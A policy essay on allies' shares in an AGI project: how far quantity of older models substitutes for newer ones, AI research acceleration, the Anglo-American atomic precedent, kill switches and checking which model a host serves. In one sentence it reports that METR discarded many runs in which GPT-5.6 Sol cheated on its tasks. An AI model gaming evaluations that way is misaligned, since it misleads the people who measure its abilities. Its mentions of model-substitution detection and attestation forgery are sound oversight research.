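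There is also reason to think that Sol's chance was close to zero. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its ranges before. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover weaknesses and parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. If every attempt needs an ability that Sol lacks, its failures aren't independent. The thousandth run would get stuck where the first one did, so a larger quota of Sol would only produce more unfinished attacks.

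On an easier network, repeated attempts clearly help. *The Last Ones*, an earlier AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. One version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At those rates, three attempts with the earlier version have a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for a single attempt with the later one. About 2.6 attempts with the earlier version would give the same chance of success as one with the later version. With only ten runs per version, this ratio could easily be far off.

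A ratio of this kind measures how much extra quantity makes up for being behind, and it can be estimated for ordinary work too. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. An agent running Astra therefore completes about 1.09 tasks an hour and one running Sol about 0.53, so an ally with Sol would need about twice as many agents to do as much work as an ally with Astra.

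| Work | Models compared | Amount of the older model that replaces the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | About 2 times as much |
| The Last Ones | Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview | About 2.6 times as much |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, perhaps no amount |

Replacing each token from a stronger model with two or three from a weaker one is often affordable. Mozilla found in August that an open model scoring two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index cost 30% as much per token, so the same money bought about 3.3 times as many tokens. Many jobs don't need the extra tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, and recommends Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, complex or long.

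More attempts help only if someone can tell which succeeded. In hacking that is obvious, because the model either gets in or doesn't, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. But if a weaker model gives ten different opinions on a tumour, a doctor still has to decide which is right, and the nine wrong ones may make that harder.

In cybersecurity, quantity also works differently for attackers and defenders. An attacker who fails 298 times will probably set off an alarm, while an ally testing its own power grid can fail as often as it likes. But finding 50 flaws doesn't help the ally if it misses the one that an attacker with a better model would use. This is the strongest case for the early access that defenders now get to new models.

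### Work that AI doesn't speed up

More tokens or a better model can be worth less than expected if something else limits the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how they use AI. On average, the scientists thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a shorter one. The study concludes that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

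Software has a similar bottleneck, and the evidence for it doesn't rely on people's memories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so some of the extra software may have had few users.

To estimate what this could mean for an ally, suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program and AI doesn't help with the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it with customers.

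- If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180%, releases go up by 30%, as in the study.
- If the ally doubles its quota and the coding becomes 5.6 times as fast, releases go up by 42%.
- If the coding takes no time at all, releases go up by 56%.

Doubling the quota would increase releases by about 9%. A better model that only wrote code faster would run into the same limit. The ally might do better to spend its next billion on testers.

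Many of these limits would be local to the ally. Two countries with the same quota could get very different results if one approved clinical trials in two months and the other took a year. The host would face similar limits at home, so its lead in AI would only slowly become a lead in finished medicines or houses. This supports the view that much of AGI's value comes from ordinary use, where a short delay matters little. It also suggests that half a share would bring more than half the value, since an ally short of laboratories couldn't make full use of the other half.

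The evidence describes today's models, though. AGI could by definition also do nearly all of the testing and planning, which might remove most of the bottleneck in software. Some of the delay in medicine would remain, because a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Being ahead may matter most in the fields with the fewest bottlenecks, such as breaking into networks, which needs no laboratory or permit.

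### Whether AI speeds up AI research

If a company's best model helps it build the next one sooner, even a short lead can grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

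The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days a year. The worked example's quota of $10 billion a year would supply more than 16,000 researchers at that rate. If the ally wanted to do its own AI research, it would probably run out of researchers and chips for experiments before it ran out of tokens.

Google DeepMind, which had similar tools, was more sceptical in October. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and investment.

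A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

These accounts may all be true. OpenAI counts the tasks its agents complete, but a lab can automate many tasks without progressing faster if it is waiting for chips to finish an experiment. Similarly, programmers can write nearly three times as much code and release only 30% more software. Google DeepMind's index comes closer to measuring progress itself, but a steady rise could hide a real contribution from AI if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the lab would otherwise have slowed down. Kavukcuoglu may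 have meant that, or the situation may have changed since October. Company leaders have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, so the October finding deserves somewhat more weight than his remark.

There is little independent evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do by themselves, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research. METR estimated that Sol could manage tasks of up to 71 hours, but the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had to discard many attempts in which the model had cheated. In November, Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, which is largely research. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

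A lead reinforces itself only if AI also helps the leader more than the followers. If every lab can buy Fable 5.2, their research speeds up by about the same amount, and the gaps needn't grow. A leader gains an advantage only from a model that others don't have, or from having more chips to run the same one. So far the two leading American companies have stayed roughly level, and open-weight models' average lag on Epoch AI's index has grown only from three months to four. Self-reinforcing leads of the kind in Sytsma's model would widen gaps much faster than that, though the effect could be present in unreleased models and not yet visible.

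### What to measure

The most useful number would be how much of an older model it takes to match the newer one at a given task. Testers could give the older model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the newer model's budget and see whether its success rate catches up. If it does, quantity can substitute for being ahead on that task, and the test shows how much is needed. If the older model's success rate levels off below the newer model's however large its budget, quantity can't make up the difference.

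AISI could start with Zero Energy. At $168 a run, 300 attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $50,000. If all 300 failed, Sol's success rate in that set-up would almost certainly be below 1%. The institute would need to try several prompts and time limits to avoid mistaking a poor set-up for a lack of ability. It would also need to run the test with active defenders.

A result from one network is weak evidence about an economy, so someone would have to repeat the exercise for the things governments want from AGI, such as designing drugs, running a tax office or finding flaws in a power grid. They would have to follow each task through to a finished result, because counting tokens or lines of code would miss the bottlenecks. The exercise would also be worth repeating with each new generation of models. If the exchange rate stayed near 2, allies who had bargained for a larger share would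 benefit, but if it rose from 2 to 20 to 200, their quotas would be losing value even while the host delivered every token.

Only the companies can properly measure whether being ahead helps them get further ahead. A lab could give its newest model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and the previous model with a larger budget to the other half, then compare how much each half's work improved the next training run. The experiment would estimate the feedback rates that Sytsma had to guess, and it would cover unreleased models, which no outside index can. An ally could ask to see the results before agreeing to a percentage.

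## Whether a share can be made to hold

Any share an ally negotiated would have to survive American presidents and congresses that had no part in the deal. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a single letter to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that allies can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. A host can also take back a share more quietly. The table assumes that the project's chips are in the United States.

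| Unit | What the host can take back | How fast | Would the ally notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | All future hours | Within a day | Yes |
| Inference quota | All future tokens, or some of their quality | Within a day | A cut-off, yes; a weaker model, perhaps not |
| Access tier | Permission to use a version, or some of its abilities | Within a day | Usually, because requests start to fail |
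| Priority | The head start on the next version | At the next release | Only if it learns when others got that version |
| Model weights | Later versions, but no copy already delivered | Over months, as the copy ages | Yes, when deliveries stop |
| Licensing money | Future payments, and any money still in American banks | By the next payment date | A missed payment, yes; a smaller base, only after an audit |

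An ally can lose its share much faster than it can replace it. If a payment doesn't arrive, the ally can borrow money for a year, but nobody lends tokens when capacity is short. Building substitute capacity normally takes about two years, though it can be faster. SpaceX, which rents out some of the world's largest AI data centres, told investors in its 2026 prospectus that it had brought its first cluster online in 122 days by converting an existing factory.

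Governments often fail to pay what they promise, too. Dennis and colleagues point out that only a handful of countries have met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. Aid is a gift, though, so this is weaker evidence about whether governments would pay what they owe a partner that has already paid its part.

### Britain's share of the atomic bomb

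The United States has led a secret project with allies to build a decisive technology once before, and the allies lost most of their share within a year of the end of the Second World War. Britain started first. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and British scientists helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. By 1943 the American programme was far larger, and the Americans were telling the British little about it. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the matter in a secret agreement signed in Quebec that August.

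The *Quebec Agreement*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave Britain no percentage share. It set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to allocate scarce materials and equipment according to an agreed programme. The committee's members and their advisers would have "complete interchange of information and ideas", and scientists in the two countries working on the same research would also share fully. The two sides would decide case by case what to share about the design and running of large plants. Neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain agreed to accept whatever post-war industrial benefits the US president considered fair.

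Britain's share therefore consisted mainly of knowledge, along with a veto and a claim on materials. A copy of the weights is the closest of the six units to this share, but an ally in Britain's position would also learn how to train the model.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials couldn't find their copy because someone had misfiled it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers made another promise, quoted in a State Department paper, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that the three governments were already arguing about what the phrase meant. Britain thought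 it covered help with large plants, and Truman did not. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested that the Americans would neither sign a new agreement nor "proceed on the basis of the agreements previously reached between us", according to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report of his letter on Papers Past.

Congress ended the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in June 1946 and the House passed by 265 votes to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August. The act barred Americans from passing restricted atomic data to any other country, including allies. Most legislators had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, because it was secret. British scientists still working in the United States lost access even to papers they had written, much as Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's own models in 2026.

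Britain kept what its people had learned. About two dozen of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and one of them, William Penney, led the team that tested a British bomb in October 1952. The British scientists knew much less about making plutonium, which fell under the case-by-case rule, so Britain had to design its own production reactors. Canada kept a laboratory at Chalk River, Ontario, where British and Canadian scientists had built a reactor.

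Britain also kept some influence over uranium, because the British and American governments had been buying ore from the Belgian Congo through a joint trust. In 1946, while they were quarrelling over information, they agreed to split the ore equally. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the bomb's use and, for two years, its claim to the Congolese ore, in return for information on a limited list of topics. This arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and gave Britain far less than Roosevelt had promised.

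Full cooperation resumed only once Britain no longer needed it to build a bomb. In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. Congress then amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. The two countries signed a new agreement in July 1958, nearly 12 years after the act, and it is still in force.

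An ally in an AGI project could copy the part of this that worked by sending engineers to the teams that train the model, because nobody can take back what they learn. But a host that knows the history might keep them away from the most useful work, and their knowledge would go out of date much faster than a physicist's did in the 1940s. Even the physicists' knowledge didn't bring Britain parity, since the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device a month after Penney's test.

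Publishing the agreement and having the Senate ratify it would help, because Congress couldn't then break it unknowingly. But Congress could still choose to break it, because in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

### Half the chips abroad and a switch in every capital

Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. The plan is meant to deter the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

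In the worked example, 500,000 chips would be outside the United States. Divided equally among eight allies, they would come to 62,500 each, more than the 50,000 in a 5% share. An ally could then keep its share of the hardware even if its agreement with Washington ended.

Whether the ally could use the hardware depends on who runs the data centre. An American company running one in Osaka would have to obey an order like the June directive. A Japanese operator could refuse if it had a working copy of the model on site and needed no American authorisation to run it. Washington could retaliate by stopping new chips, spare parts and new versions of the model. If 6% of the ally's 50,000 chips failed every year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have about 41,500 after three years. By then, the model would be much more out of date than the hardware.

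Siting also gives the host something to lose. If the United States broke the agreement, it would keep 500,000 chips instead of a million, when rivals might be close behind. That is a serious loss in a race, but a government that thought it already had a decisive lead might accept it.

A kill switch lets an ally threaten to destroy the project's value, but it doesn't deliver the ally's tokens. It also has to work inside a building that American soldiers might control. If the switch relies on a stop signal, they can block it by unplugging the cable. Regular authorisations, like those that could keep secure weight modules running, would be harder to defeat because unplugging the cable would stop the chips too, though the soldiers could still try to modify the chips.

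The founders would also have to agree on who may use the switch. If any one of the nine could shut everything down, and each had a 3% chance a year of doing so through error, malice or a hacked account, the project would have a 24% chance of a needless shutdown every year. If six had to agree, needless shutdowns would be rare, but a single ally that the host had cut off could not use the switch alone to protect itself.

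Even a reliable switch would deter only acts as drastic as a seizure. If the host cut one ally's quota from 5% to 4%, no government would turn off the AI in its own hospitals, and in everyone else's, to recover one percentage point.

### What a supplier can reclaim in 90 days

Anthropic itself depends on computing that its supplier can take back. In May 2026 it rented capacity from SpaceX, and Elon Musk posted that SpaceX could reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) reported the post but found it unclear whether the contract had such a clause. SpaceX's prospectus includes a much broader right. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, but after the first three months either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that it could then use the capacity for its own projects.

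The companies have since expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), quoting Anthropic's October filing, puts the new commitment at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Neither side can cancel the two main agreements until January and March 2027 respectively, but after that the notice period is still 90 days.

SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that if it lost its customer, it could easily redeploy the capacity because computing was so scarce. In the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. As long as others are waiting for the same chips, a host can replace an ally that pays for its quota more easily than the ally can replace the host, so the ally's money may give it less influence than it expects.

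A notice period should be as long as it takes to find a substitute. At SpaceX's original price, renting 50,000 chips elsewhere would cost about $190 million a month, if another provider had them available. If the ally had to build replacement capacity instead, 90 days' notice would leave a gap of about 21 months. Two years' notice would remove most of that risk in a commercial dispute, but it wouldn't bind a government that claimed an emergency and cut the ally off immediately.

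### Penalties and reserves

In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues call access to AI "fragile and reversible" and ask the G7 to adopt binding access rights and continuity clauses. Such clauses would need a penalty. The ally in the worked example would have lost tokens worth about $490 million during the 18 days of the June restrictions. A penalty of twice that, nearly $1 billion, might stop a host from cutting off an ally for convenience, but it wouldn't stop a host that expected the cutoff to win trade concessions worth $15 billion a year.

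Someone also has to enforce the penalty. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium on national security grounds. Four countries, including Norway, a NATO ally, brought cases at the World Trade Organization, whose panels ruled in 2022 that the tariffs broke trade rules. Washington refused to remove them and said the organisation had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It would probably give a tribunal for AGI the same answer.

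Companies may be willing to challenge a suspension order in the host's courts. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised European customers it would sue if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit is useful against an order without a legal basis, but winning after six months doesn't undo the harm to a hospital that went without the service in the meantime. Judges are also reluctant to overrule a president on security, especially when the evidence is secret. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models relies on a classified threshold, so an ally might not be able to find out which rule it had supposedly broken.

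A penalty is more reliable if the ally already holds the money. The host could deposit $1 billion in the ally's central bank when the agreement starts, and the ally would keep it if the host cut off access. Neither side would need to go to court. The money has to be held in the ally's country because governments can freeze foreign deposits under their control, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Paying in advance also reduces the commitment problem that Powell described.

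The ally could also keep chips in reserve. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give, 500 chips would cost between $15 million and $25 million, and they could run 5,000 agents on an open-weight model a few months behind the best. That is a fiftieth of the ally's quota of agents, but enough to keep essential work in hospitals and power companies going. Although the ally would still lose most of its share, the host could no longer threaten it with an immediate breakdown of public services.

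Allies can also withhold things the host needs. Besides chip-making equipment, Forethought suggests, they could withhold workers and customers by banning their citizens from working on American AI projects and closing their markets to American AI products. Most of these threats would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, the machines already in American factories would go on making chips, at least until they needed repairs. The host, by contrast, can cut off an ally's tokens in a day. Of the things an ally might supply, only electricity for data centres on its own soil could be cut off as quickly.

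### Whether the ally gets the model it was promised

An ally can count the tokens it receives, but the count doesn't show which model produced them. A host short of chips could compress the model to save memory, shorten its reasoning, or pass some requests to a smaller model, and still deliver the ally's full quota every day.

An ally could check which model its host is serving by giving it tasks with known answers. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about seven points on OpenAI's test of everyday computer tasks. If a host promised Astra and served Sol, the ally could tell after about 480 such tasks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the swap. If the host swapped only one request in ten, the ally would need about 46,000 tasks, which would occupy fewer than a fifth of its 250,000 agents for about 40 minutes. But the host could learn to recognise the test tasks and use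 the better model for them. Volkswagen did something similar for years with software that detected emissions tests in its diesel cars. The ally would therefore have to hide its test tasks in ordinary work.

A more sensitive method compares how the answers vary. Models choose words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, and the pattern of variation differs between models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from a model under test with answers generated from the original weights. With about ten answers per question, their test detected an altered model 77% of the time in the median case. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

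A mismatch does not prove fraud, because a provider may have openly compressed the model or changed a setting, and the answers may be just as good. The method also misses some substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests struggled to detect compressed models and providers that swapped the model for only some requests.

Anyone can download Llama to get genuine answers for comparison, but only the host would have the AGI model. The ally's inspectors could record a large set of answers under supervision when the host first delivers each version. Alternatively, the ally could send the same questions through its own account and an ordinary American one, then compare the answers. That comparison would test equal treatment without anyone seeing the weights, though it couldn't show whether the host's own agencies were using something better.

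Hardware attestation, the signed statement that a chip sends in confidential computing, could provide stronger evidence. The statement would have to include a fingerprint of the model file, a short number that changes if even one weight changes. It would also have to cover the settings, or the host could shorten the model's reasoning without the ally noticing. Finally, it would have to cover the encrypted connection to the ally. Otherwise, the host could use a few correctly configured machines to sign statements while other machines answered the ally's requests.

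Researchers have already forged such statements. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from recent Intel processors and undermine the protection those processors give NVIDIA's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host of a data centre in Virginia has. Attestation would catch an honest host's mistakes, such as an operator loading last month's version, but if the host is intent on cheating, the ally would do better to inspect the machines itself, at random and with little warning.

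### When the host has good reason to stop

If the host can't withdraw a share, it also can't stop an ally from misusing it. The history of the atomic project supports the Americans on this point. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. British officials had vouched for him. By the time he confessed in January 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a close copy. The scandal set back talks on renewing cooperation with Britain.

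An ally could make the same mistake with AI through one dishonest contractor. Dennis and colleagues warn that some ways of sharing AI capabilities make it practically impossible to restrict their use or recall them once they have spread widely. Money carries little of this risk, because an ally would have to buy something with it before launching a cyberattack.

But a share that the host can withdraw is also a means of pressure. Dennis and colleagues describe how this could develop without bad intentions at the start. A country accepts access to AI on good terms and builds its economy and public services around it, and a later government in the leading state threatens to revoke access unless the country changes some policy. The leading state could also restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to ease the restrictions as if that were a concession. Even genuine safety rules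 can entrench the stronger side. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but left a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

A rich ally would have more alternatives than a poor country, but it might also be more dependent. An ally that used its quota for 1% of its office work could manage without it for a month. One that had replaced a million workers with 250,000 agents might give in within days of losing them, so a larger share could leave an ally less free to refuse.

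A limited right to suspend access would be a reasonable compromise. The United States could suspend an ally's access on its own for up to 30 days if it gave the other founders its reasons, but any extension would need the agreement of six of the nine founders. Where possible, it would have to suspend only the abilities in question, for instance by blocking help with hacking while hospitals kept their access. The host would later make up the missed tokens unless the founders concluded that the ally had misused the model. After an 18-day suspension like the one in June, it would owe the ally in the worked example about 39 trillion tokens. Supplying them over 90 days would take 5,000 extra chips, raising the number the ally normally uses by a fifth.

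The United States would keep the power to act quickly in a real emergency, but could not use it indefinitely without persuading other governments. The treaty would also need to limit the total days of suspension per year, since the United States could otherwise begin a new suspension as soon as the old one expired.
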